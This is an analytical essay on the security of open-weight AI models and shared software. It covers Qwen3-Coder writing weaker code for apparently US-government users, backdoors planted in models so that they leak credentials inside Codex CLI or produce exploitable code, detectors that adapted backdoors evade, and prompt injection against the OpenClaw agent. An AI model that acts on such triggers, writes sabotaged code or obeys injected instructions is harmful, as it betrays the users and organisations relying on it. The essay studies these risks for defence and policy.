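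In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The models had a harmless planted behaviour of continuing in French or German when a certain sequence appeared in an English prompt. Someone with only hosted access would have seen the language change and nothing more. The team compared prompts containing the sequence with ordinary text and with translation tasks, and found features that separated them almost perfectly. But the features that detected the sequence did not necessarily control the switch of language. The team could suppress the switch by turning off other features later in the model's processing. So a researcher can find a reliable internal sign of a fault without finding its cause.

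*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scored groups of prompts by how unusual a model's internal activity was in response to them. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the group about politically sensitive topics in China stood out most. The researchers took this as a sign that someone had deliberately trained the model to censor these topics, rather than the model just absorbing the censorship from its original training text. Anyone using the model through a website could have noticed the censorship, but would have had little evidence about how it got there.

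### A flaw in Qwen3-Coder

In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five programming models, four Chinese and one American, varying who the user seemed to be. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the prompt described the user as working for the US government. Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's open-weight model, changed the most, with roughly 130 per cent more vulnerabilities than for a neutral user. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote safer code for the government. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five.

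Booz Allen used both hosted services and local copies, though hosted access alone would have revealed the pattern. Its tests did not establish why the pattern existed. The company acknowledged that it had not shown a backdoor or deliberate insertion. It suggested that the pattern came from how developers built the models, including their use of training data shaped by Chinese information controls.

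Hirundo, a company that sells edits to AI models, then tested a downloaded copy of the model. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo asked it to build the same web service, which stores users' private secrets, and changed only the phrase saying who the customer was. The model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. Hirundo attacked each running app with ready-made exploits and counted it as hackable if any of them worked. According to the Russian technology site ixbt, in *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), 70 per cent of the apps for the American customer were hackable, compared with 59 per cent for the Chinese one. Adding an instruction to write secure code did not close the gap between the American customer and a neutral one.

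Hirundo next edited the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When it repeated the test, the gap was gone, and on ten other coding tasks the edited model built working apps as often as the original. Hirundo then published the edited model. If it had only had hosted access, it could have measured the gap, but it could not have ruled out that the hosting company was adding its own instructions. It also could not have edited the model or shared the edited version with anyone else.

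Hirundo's evidence is too weak to support its claim to have proved where the flaw lies. The gap between 70 and 59 per cent is about 21 apps out of 190. If the model treated both customers alike, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance in about one comparison in forty, and Hirundo made several comparisons. The test used one programming task, and the company profits if people want the edit. The edit may also have changed more than the model's politics, so the gap's disappearance does not prove that political training caused it. The effect is far smaller than Booz Allen's 130 per cent, although Booz Allen counted flaws in the code and Hirundo counted apps that an attack could break into. But other researchers can check all this, because both versions of the model and the benchmark that supplied the attacks are public. They could not do so if Alibaba had kept the model closed.

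### The missing contributions

People who download Qwen3-Coder from Alibaba still get the original model, without Hirundo's repairs. Nobel and colleagues argue that this is typical of open-weight models and removes much of what made open-source software good.

Their argument begins with how open-source software improves. They think its main innovation was social and depended on two practices, the pull request and the fork. A pull request is a change that someone proposes for the original project to adopt. Intel and AMD write the code that makes Linux work well on their chips and send it to the main project, and everyone else who uses Linux benefits. A fork is a copy that is developed separately from the original. Apple built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from earlier open-source projects, which was possible because it had their source code and not only the finished programs.

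Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't contribute improvements to a model or fork it with the weights alone. To propose an improvement with any confidence, a contributor has to predict how it will affect the model, which requires understanding the training data and experimenting with it. A fork requires complete control over the design, including the freedom to change the architecture. A new architecture needs new weights, which have to come from training data. Nobody can recover that data from the old weights, because training discards information. Nobel and colleagues compare this to working out a cake's ingredients and how it was baked from the finished cake. Outsiders who adjust the weights also have to do it again each time the developer releases a new model.

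Outsiders can make small changes to a model but depend on its developer for anything more fundamental. No engineer outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. Nobel and colleagues accept that many people can test an open-weight model for faults, as they can test software. But a business that finds a deep flaw may have to ask the developer to repair it, much as it would with a closed model. Nobel and colleagues see one advantage in these limits, since people who want to misuse a model face them too.

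Someone can fine-tune a model, measure the result and find that it is better without seeing the developer's training data, so the claim that a contributor must experiment with the original data is too strong. Hirundo says its edit made a model more secure in this way. Luria also reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, have both built models on Moonshot's Kimi. Thomson Reuters developed its in-house model from Alibaba's Qwen. These companies presumably think their versions do their particular jobs better than the originals, though that is a commercial judgement and not a measurement.

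The point about sending improvements back is stronger. If two programmers change different parts of Linux, the maintainers can read both changes and accept both. Two teams that fine-tune the same model change the same numbers, called weights. People do merge the weights of different versions, but Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that merging can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A reviewer could not see this by reading the merged weights. Outsiders can usefully send back a test that exposes the fault, or examples of better behaviour for the next round of training, and the developer decides whether to use them.

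Hirundo also had to start again with each model. Earlier in the same month it had edited another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6, to reduce the share of censored or party-aligned answers on sensitive topics from 89.8 to 2.8 per cent. That edit did not change Qwen3-Coder, which needed its own. Alibaba's next model will need another unless the company changes its training.

Missing data is not the whole problem, since fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia do not improve in the way Linux does. Having the data does allow some work that weights alone do not. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which researchers removed material about biological weapons and similar dangers from the training data and produced models that knew much less about them. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, although it also threw out many harmless documents. Filtering did not work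 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, however. Outsiders who have only the weights cannot easily tell why the results differ, because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used.

But having the training data does not remove the cost of training. A programmer who changes a few lines of Linux can build and test the new version the same day. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who changes a model's training data may learn only at the end of a long run that the change did not work, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. Few volunteers can afford one such run, let alone the many attempts a busy software project makes in a week. Training datasets may be the closest thing to software's shared development, since several groups have published theirs along with the methods they used to select the text, and others can build on them.

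So the argument is mostly right about open-weight models, but these models lack more than data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, who made the argument, later took a more detailed view in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026). They separate an AI system into components, each of which can be more or less open, and deny that openness is good or bad in itself.

### Planted backdoors

Qwen3-Coder's flaw may be an accident of training, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately and might be triggered by a particular phrase in the model's input. Open release lets more people plant one, because anyone can download a model, alter it and publish the result under a plausible name.

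In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran it inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. According to Help Net Security, the researchers concluded that "almost nothing you run today would notice" if someone had altered a company's model this way. Digital Trends describes a similar experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, who spent under $100 to make an open-weight model write exploitable code.

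The BadEngram attack, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, targets the built-in memory of some recent models. According to *BadEngram* (2026), the altered model behaved as the attacker wanted on 96.6 per cent of inputs with the trigger and on 0.1 per cent of similar inputs without it. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6 per cent. The attack left the main body of the weights untouched, so comparing only that part with the original would have shown no difference.

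All three attacks change a model after its original training. If the developer has signed the original model's files, a user can check that a copy matches them, which would expose this kind of tampering. A signature does not help if the developer planted the backdoor, or if poisoned data got into the original training without the developer noticing.

### Why testing cannot prove that a backdoor is absent

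If a tester gives a model 10,000 varied prompts and it behaves well every time, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts *of the same kind*. This result is useful for accidental faults, because the users' prompts will resemble the tester's, but it is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because the attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary prompts do not contain.

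Testers cannot try every possible trigger. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about ten million years, and a real trigger might be longer, or might be a topic or situation rather than a phrase. Testers also have to recognise the bad behaviour when they see it, which is difficult if it is a subtle flaw in otherwise good code.

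Anderson's result that openness helps attackers and defenders equally does not hold for backdoors. His model assumes that both sides search at random for flaws neither knows about, but whoever planted a backdoor already knows where it is, so only the defenders have to search. On the limits of testing, Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

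Testing finds some backdoors. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers tested six fine-tuned open models by feeding each model's answers back to it as new input. This set off a trigger in 2.16 per cent of runs, compared with 0.83 per cent when they repeated the same prompt. At 2.16 per cent a run, a hundred runs would have an almost 90 per cent chance of exposing a backdoor. But the rate was 7 per cent for one model, and neither method found anything in another, so a clean result could mean that a model is safe or that it has a backdoor that these methods miss. The feedback method also raised two false alarms in 1,185 runs on clean models.

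### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Microsoft's scanner looks inside the model instead, using three signs its researchers found in backdoored models. First, when the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor and can be made to repeat them. Third, part of the trigger phrase, sometimes a single token, is usually enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search much smaller. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce the three signs.

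*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Each of these backdoors produced a fixed response. When the backdoor instead made the model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner found a usable trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

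Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models, it would still pass all thirteen about half the time. Suppose 10 in 10,000 published models have a backdoor. A scanner with that error rate would catch about nine of them and also flag about 500 clean models, which someone would have to investigate.

The scanner also relies on the model repeating what it memorised. The researchers who studied censorship in Qwen tried this step on a Harry Potter backdoor of their own, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. Attackers can study a published detector and adapt their backdoors to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a method that reads the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the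 16 that an attacker had adapted to evade it, and those backdoors still worked.

The longest effort so far is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger was probably the most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing. They describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. They also found that models develop "natural" backdoors by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which attackers could also exploit. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't show that anyone planted it, and the same doubt applies to Qwen3-Coder.

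Researchers have had more success detecting backdoors as they activate. In controlled experiments, simple classifiers detected from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. They ranked a bad case as more suspicious than a good one more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone running an open-weight model could add such a monitor, though these results come from backdoors that researchers built for the experiments.

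Removing a backdoor is harder than discarding the model. Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet remove one and be certain that nothing remains, although some recent training methods have reduced backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. If a third party altered the copy, the user can delete it and download the developer's original, but there is no clean original if the developer is the suspect. Customers of a closed model are in that position from the start, and they cannot run Microsoft's scanner because it needs the model's files.

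## Quality when anyone can publish: the web and shared AI models

Few people who download a model will scan it for backdoors first. Most will choose one that others recommend, or that scores well and runs fast enough on their machine. People have chosen websites and web software in much the same way for more than thirty years, and researchers have measured the web long enough to tell which problems faded and which persisted.

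### What cheap publishing does to quality

When publishing is easy, more people do it, and they make more good things and more bad things. Users can't reliably pick the good ones because they can judge only some qualities. They notice when a program is slow or lacks a feature, but they usually don't find out that it is insecure until someone breaks into it.

Suppose that 1,000 people each have 100 hours to write a contact form for websites. Half spend all their time on features, and the other half spend 80 hours on features and 20 on security. Say that 50 per cent of the forms in the first group have a serious flaw, compared with 10 per cent in the second, so that 300 of the 1,000 are flawed. Each form scores one point for every hour its author spent on features, multiplied by the author's talent, which varies evenly from 0 to 1. The authors who spent time on security cannot score above 80,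 but a fifth of the others do. The 100 forms with the best features therefore all come from authors who ignored security. Someone who picks one of those 100 has a 50 per cent chance of getting a flawed form, compared with 30 per cent for someone who picks at random.

Now suppose that publishing is expensive and only ten people do it, five of each kind. The best form scores about 85 on average, instead of nearly 100. There are about three flawed forms instead of 300, but the form with the best features still has a 43 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Limiting who can publish greatly reduces the number of bad products, but it only slightly reduces the risk from the most popular one unless someone also checks security before a product is published.

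Two other changes would help much more. If a free tool did the 20 hours of security work for everybody, the most popular form would have a 10 per cent risk and everyone could still publish. If users could see which forms were secure, they could choose the best of the secure ones, which scores nearly 80 and also has a 10 per cent risk.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because people who are good at features are often good at security too, and popular products earn money that their makers can spend on protection. Web Almanac's *Security*, part of a yearly survey of the web, reports that 67 per cent of the 1,000 most popular sites use X-Frame-Options, a setting that stops other sites from embedding a page to trick its visitors, compared with only 30 per cent of all sites. Popularity is therefore some evidence of hidden quality, but a third of the most popular sites lack even this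 simple protection.

### Faulty pages and the failure of XHTML

Anyone with a text editor could write an early web page in HTML, the language that marks which parts of a text are headings, paragraphs or links. Many authors made mistakes, such as leaving a tag unclosed, but browsers guessed what the author had meant and showed the page anyway. Browser makers had little choice, because users would blame the browser if a page failed in it but worked in a rival. But each browser guessed in its own way, so a page might look right in one and wrong in another.

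The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which set the standards for HTML, tried to fix this with XHTML, a version of HTML that follows the strict grammar of another language, XML. Under XML's rules, if a page contains a mistake, the browser shows an error message instead of the page. Most authors who adopted XHTML avoided this by having their servers label the pages as ordinary HTML, so browsers kept displaying pages with mistakes. By October 2006, according to a history of HTML published by O'Reilly, no major browser had implemented the next version, XHTML 2.

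That month Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and directed the W3C, conceded that the switch had failed. He wrote that the public had not moved "largely because the browsers didn't complain". 456 Berea Street's *New W3C working group to improve HTML* raised the possibility that asking people to write valid HTML would have been an easier first step. In 2008, Hawkes-Lewis suggested on a standards mailing list that the advantages of XML may not have been persuasive. These explanations are consistent with each other. Strict pages looked the same to visitors as sloppy ones, so authors gained nothing visible from the extra work.

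The W3C then agreed to work with the WHAT Working Group, which people from several browser makers had started to improve HTML gradually. The resulting HTML standard sets out, step by step, what a browser must do with any text, including faulty text. A missing tag now produces the same page in every modern browser. People who write web pages still make these mistakes, but the mistakes do less harm because a few teams of professional programmers dealt with them in the browser instead of waiting for millions of authors to improve.

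### Plug-ins, old libraries and inaccessible pages

Mistakes in HTML mostly spoil the look of a page, whereas mistakes in programs can let intruders in. PHP, a 1990s programming language, made it easy for beginners to write programs that run on a web server. Their programs often passed whatever a visitor typed straight to the site's database, so an attacker could type in database commands. WordPress, an open-source program written in PHP, lets people run a site without writing code. In July 2026 it ran 41.5 per cent of all websites, according to Swif's *WordPress security statistics* (2026). Site owners add features by installing plug-ins, which anyone can write. A plug-in normally has access to the whole site, so a flaw in a contact form plug-in can expose the whole site.

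Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counted 11,334 new vulnerabilities in WordPress and its add-ons in 2025, 42 per cent more than in 2024. Plug-ins accounted for 91 per cent and themes, which control a site's appearance, for nearly all the rest. Researchers reported only six in the WordPress core, all of them minor, although a serious core flaw called wp2shell came to light in 2026. Many people look after the core, while one busy person may be responsible for a plug-in. For 46 per cent of the new vulnerabilities, the developer had not released a fix when the flaw became public.

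Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 2,738 new vulnerabilities and 474,000 infected sites in the first three months of 2026. The number of vulnerabilities is close to Patchstack's pace for 2025. Both companies sell protection for WordPress sites and gain from alarming figures. Most of the flaws are not very dangerous. Patchstack expected attackers to use only 17 per cent of the flaws it counted in automated mass attacks, and Wordfence rated 158 of its 2,738 as a high threat.

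Patchstack's report also allows a comparison with closed development, because outside researchers cannot easily get the code of many paid plug-ins and themes. In 2025 Patchstack went looking for serious flaws in these products, and 76 per cent of the valid reports about them described flaws that attackers could exploit in practice, compared with 36 per cent of new vulnerabilities overall. Attackers exploited three times as many flaws in paid components as in free ones. The first comparison is shaky because Patchstack was searching for serious flaws in paid products, and neither comparison accounts for how many sites use each kind. But attackers chose their own targets, and the second comparison gives no support to the idea that keeping plug-in code from outsiders protects the sites that run it.

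Old code is a separate problem. Most sites rely on libraries written in JavaScript, a language that runs in the visitor's browser. A site can load a library from a public server or combine it with the rest of its code in a single file called a bundle. Swierzy, Ohm and Meier (2025) examined the 100,000 most popular domains in *Insecure Ingredients?*. On average, 35 per cent of the libraries that a site loaded from public servers had a known vulnerability, compared with about 3 per cent of those in bundles. Old copies of jQuery, once the most popular JavaScript library, were by far the most common source of these vulnerabilities. A quarter of the versions that sites requested from jQuery's own server dated from 2016 or earlier, so many of these sites are probably no longer maintained.

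A known flaw in a library does not always give an attacker a way into the site, so the 35 per cent figure overstates the danger. The figure for bundles comes only from sites that publish a file listing the bundles' contents, and those sites may not be typical. But the findings are broadly consistent, and more than three-quarters of the sites with bundles had not updated them within 16 weeks, which visitors could not have known from looking at the sites.

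Faults can also be obvious to a few people and invisible to everyone else. Each year WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, runs an automatic checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites to find barriers to disabled people, such as images without descriptions that a blind person's software can read aloud. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. According to Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026), 97.8 per cent of the pages failed in 2019 and 95.9 per cent in 2026. Ott thinks a statistician would attribute this change to normal variation.

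Part of the rise in errors comes from bigger pages. According to *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Cutmore, 2026), the average home page now has 1,437 elements, 22.5 per cent more than a year before, while the error rate fell from about 4.3 to 3.9 per hundred elements. The technical solutions have existed for years. WebAIM argues that the barriers persist partly because organisations easily overlook their effect on disabled users, as one would expect when the people who approve a page never meet the barriers themselves.

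### What made the web safer

The clearest success is encryption. Without HTTPS, anyone on the same network can read and alter the traffic. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file that proves to the browser that it has reached the right site. Site owners generally had to buy one, install it and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, which a nonprofit group launched in 2015 with money from Mozilla, Cisco and others, gives certificates away. Software on the site's own server requests and renews them automatically.

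*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45 per cent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020. ISRG (2025), the group that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the share in the Firefox browser rose from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent worldwide and near 95 per cent in the United States. Some of the remaining unencrypted traffic is on private networks, where certificates are harder to get.

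Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the spread of HTTPS, as Aas (2025) acknowledges in *A Note from our Executive Director*. Browsers also began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure", and later to try HTTPS first. But more than half of all sites in the Web Almanac survey use a Let's Encrypt certificate, so the free service was a major cause. Similar changes helped in the contact-form example. Let's Encrypt made a hidden quality free and automatic, and the browser changes let users see it.

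Browser makers pushed sites toward HTTPS slowly. In 2025 Google announced that, from October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. Thompson and colleagues say that stronger measures became possible only because nearly all sites already use HTTPS. A browser that had refused unencrypted pages in 2015 would have blocked more than half the web, and users would have switched browsers. The XHTML standard had similarly required browsers to reject malformed pages.

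Isolation protects users without any help from the sites. A browser runs each page in a sandbox, a closed-off space where it cannot read the files on the computer or the email open in another tab. This limits the damage an incompetent or hostile author can do to a visitor. The effect is hard to measure by comparing before and after, because every user gets the sandbox with the browser. Sites can also ask for extra isolation through settings sent with each page. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis*, counted these settings for the first time in June 2026 and found the most common one on 97,929 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, or 12 per cent. In the Web Almanac survey, 5.6 per cent of the sites using one such setting had given it an invalid value, which browsers ignore.

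Defaults work similarly, because the site owner doesn't have to know about them. Let's Encrypt first issued a million certificates in a day in 2018, after Squarespace and Shopify, which host other people's sites and shops, built it into their services. About 96 per cent of the sites made with GoDaddy's website builder have a content security policy, a list of rules about what a page may load and run, compared with 22 per cent of all sites. Cloudflare handles traffic for 44 per cent of the sites in Helme's study, and when it switched on an error-reporting feature for them, the number of sites with that feature rose from about 12,000 to 289,000.

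Hosted services like these are closed in the sense that the company controls the software, and for settings of this kind they do better than sites that people run themselves. But a company can't make its defaults so strict that they break its customers' sites. Nearly half of the content security policies that Helme found contain an exception that lets through many of the attacks such a policy should stop, and 163,114 sites still send an instruction for a security feature that browsers have removed. The table shows how unevenly the web has improved.

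| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads over HTTPS in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020, little change since) |
| Popular sites that send visitors to HTTPS | 62,043 (2015) | 658,038 (2026) |
| Popular sites with a content security policy | 1,365 (2015) | 170,057 (2026) |
| Popular sites that Helme graded F for their security settings | 69% (2022) | 54% (2026) |
| Home pages with detectable accessibility errors | 97.8% (2019) | 95.9% (2026) |

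Encryption improved the most because machines could do all the work and browsers could check the result. Accessibility has not been automated in the same way. Software can flag a missing image description, but a person usually has to judge whether a description is good.

### What model hubs hold

The main place to publish AI models is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model or a dataset for others to download. By July 2026 it held two million open models, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI.

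Only some kinds of model are cheap to publish. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a modern model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Paxton-Fear's backdoor experiment, however, showed that altering an existing model can cost less than $100. Most of the two million models are therefore presumably small or are altered copies of models from a much smaller number of developers.

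Openness has led to good models as well as a large number of them. Tan and colleagues describe several projects by volunteers and nonprofit groups whose models, including some that link images with text, matched or beat similar closed models when they came out. Research groups in Europe have used public computers to build models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and other languages, because most of the successful models concentrated on English and a few other major languages. But with many groups splitting the public computing power, none had enough to build a model that could compete with the best.

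Someone choosing a model on Hugging Face can see its size, its popularity and often its test scores. For anything else they depend mainly on the model card, a page where the publisher describes the model. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that the documentation features linked to a model's popularity were those that help users understand the model, try it, find related work and cite it. Of the 18 popular cards it examined closely, 12 had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

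Documentation is much thinner across the hub as a whole. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 Hugging Face models and found an entry for safety risks in 10 per cent, for technical limitations in 17 per cent and for training datasets in 39 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because the same count found no statement of intended use for any model, although some cards plainly have one. An earlier count of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets and 18 per cent gave information about bias. The exact share of models that disclose their training datasets is therefore uncertain, but both counts found that most do not.

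Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models and found that 99.6 per cent had a card and 75 per cent had some text about safety. But it counted keywords, so a card that warns users to do their own safety testing could count the same as one that reports the results of a thorough test. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded by hand how deeply 100 cards covered each subject. More than 90 per cent described the model's architecture and its test scores, and about 65 per cent covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. As the contact-form example predicts, publishers gave the most detail about what users already compare.

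None of these studies tested the models, so they can't show how many work badly or behave dangerously. They do show that most users can find out only by testing a model themselves. This lack of information matters most for derived models, because a developer's safety tests apply to the original and fine-tuning can undo the safe behavior they measured, even unintentionally. Some publishers remove the safeguards on purpose and advertise the result. Research cited in *When Models Meet Users* found that as a model ages, its publisher's updates increasingly change the description and settings rather than the weights. A faulty derived model will therefore probably go unfixed, like the sites with jQuery from 2016.

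Tan and colleagues argue that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many are research projects that nobody prepared for public use, and safety work needs steady funding, which volunteers can't rely on. This is plausible for most of the two million shared models, but not necessarily for the ones people use most. Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI can afford to run the same tests on an open-weight model as on a closed one, and each company decides whether to do so.

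### OpenClaw

The quickest test of these ideas came from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread very fast in early 2026. OpenClaw is an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions as well as answer questions. It has no model of its own, and users can connect it to a closed or open-weight one. Its problems are therefore evidence about letting anyone publish and run AI software, not about publishing weights.

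*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it worked in February 2026. A program called the gateway runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. When the user sends a message, the gateway collects the chat history, a list of the tools the agent may use and any relevant "skills", which are add-ons that teach the agent particular tasks. It passes all this to the language model, which decides what to do. The agent can write code and run programs, and it has broad access to the computer.

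This access makes the assistant useful, but it also makes ordinary flaws more serious. Suppose the agent reads the user's email and one message contains hidden instructions to copy a password file and send it to a stranger. A language model receives the user's request and the text of the email in the same form, and it may obey both. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An ordinary email program would not act on the message, because it never treats the text of an email as a command. In the contact-form example, authors chose between features and security because they had limited time. An agent's developer faces a harder choice, because the access that attracts users also creates the danger.

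The best first-hand evidence about OpenClaw's flaws comes from *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), which drew on more than 25,000 posts in OpenClaw forums on Reddit and 358 reports labelled as security problems on GitHub, where developers work on the code. The researchers kept 162 of the posts and confirmed 180 of the reports. They matched the reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 weaknesses of 59 types. These were mostly familiar mistakes made worse by an agent's memory, stored passwords and freedom to act.

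*ASTELD* (2026) found that public trackers had listed more than 100 security warnings about OpenClaw within five months of its rise, including several of the highest severity. It also repeats estimates from other organisations' scans that about 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet, that more than 30,000 had significant security problems, and that attackers could have taken control of more than 15,000 by known methods. The scanners may have counted differently, so these figures indicate only the scale. If they are right, about 3 per cent of the exposed installations were open to a known attack. Owners who talk to the assistant through a messaging app usually do not need to make the gateway reachable by strangers, so many of the 500,000 were probably exposed by accident.

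Hundreds of thousands of people ran OpenClaw without anyone having to approve it first, and they chose it for what it could do. Because its code and bug reports were public, researchers could describe its flaws in detail within months. Outsiders cannot do this for most closed agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* says that companies often model their own agents on open projects like OpenClaw or build on a copy of the code. If so, some closed products may have inherited the same flaws.

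Research on OpenClaw is still patchy. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that most studies examine a single type of attack or part of the system. One study it covers scanned many agent skills for flaws but could not always distinguish malicious skills from carelessly written ones or from legitimate security tools. Skills are to OpenClaw roughly what plug-ins are to WordPress, and 91 per cent of the WordPress flaws were in plug-ins.

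### Which of the web's remedies could work for AI

AI models have no close equivalent to the rule for handling faulty HTML, because nobody can write down the correct answer to every question someone might ask one. A standard can state what a browser must do with a missing tag because the possible mistakes are limited and everyone can agree on one result.

Signed model files are a partial equivalent of website certificates. Both prove only where something came from, not that the site is honest or the model is good.

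A free, automatic check of how a model behaves would help more, but it is much harder to provide. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that the person asking for a certificate controls the site, which takes a computer seconds. Testing a model takes expensive computing, and a good result only covers requests like those in the test. Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for the parts of open AI that volunteers cannot afford. Let's Encrypt is a good precedent for a few sponsors funding something that everyone uses, though a certificate costs far less to issue than a model does to test.

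*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) proposes having a language model write the model card instead. This could fill many of the blanks on Hugging Face, since publishers often have the information but don't write it up. But a language model cannot supply the results of a safety test that nobody ran, and a fluent card might make an untested model look carefully made.

Warnings on models with no entry for safety risks would work badly for now. Google held back its strongest warnings about sites without HTTPS until nearly all page loads used it, so that most people would rarely see one. If only 10 per cent of models have such an entry, a hub would have to warn about all the rest, and users would learn to ignore the warnings. A hub could start with the 500 most-downloaded models, three-quarters of which already have some safety information on their cards, and ask for test results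 before it recommends a model.

Isolation carries over best from the web to shared AI models, because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the model is good. The software around a model decides which files it can read, which programs it can run and whether it can send anything out. Krikorian argues that this layer matters more than the model, since two developers can build a scam-call operation and a nurses' advice line from the same weights. He is right about accidents, but scammers write their own software and will leave out such limits.

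Agents also need more access than web pages do. A browser can isolate a page completely because the page rarely needs the user's files, but an assistant has to read email in order to answer it. The researchers who studied the reports about OpenClaw collected 543 suggestions from users and developers for making it safer. They grouped these into seven strategies and concluded that no single fix would be enough. Most owners will not work through seven strategies, so the default settings matter a great deal. The developers could keep the gateway unreachable from the internet by default, or have the agent ask before it runs a program for the first time. Each of these defaults would make the assistant a little less impressive on the first day, and a rival project could leave them out.

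On the web, the companies that changed defaults for large numbers of people had customers who were unlikely to leave over a setting they never noticed. Hugging Face may be in a similar position with published models, since so many publishers and users already depend on it. That would give one company a good deal of influence over which models people find, and publishers who dislike its rules can put their files elsewhere.

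## Unpaid maintainers and tampered packages

Hugging Face distributes AI models much as package registries have long distributed software. A registry is a public collection of ready-made components, called packages, that a programmer can add to a project with a single command. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, anyone with an account can publish a package. Registries save programmers a lot of work, but they also leave companies relying on code from people they have never heard of.

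### How millions came to depend on one or two people

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that has billions of installations. A diagram in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) shows a modern program as a layer of the maker's own code on top of rows of open-source components. Many of those components depend on others. According to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), 1,703 npm packages depend on keyv, a small library for storing data. Anyone who installs one of them also gets keyv, usually without noticing.

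Many components start as one person's solution to their own problem. Copying software costs nothing, so the number of users can grow from ten to ten million without anyone hiring a second programmer. More users bring the author of a free package more bug reports, but no sales revenue to hire help. Each business that uses the package also gains by leaving the upkeep to others, which is the free-riding Anderson described. CISA warns of a "tragedy of the commons" and wants every company that uses open-source components to contribute to them.

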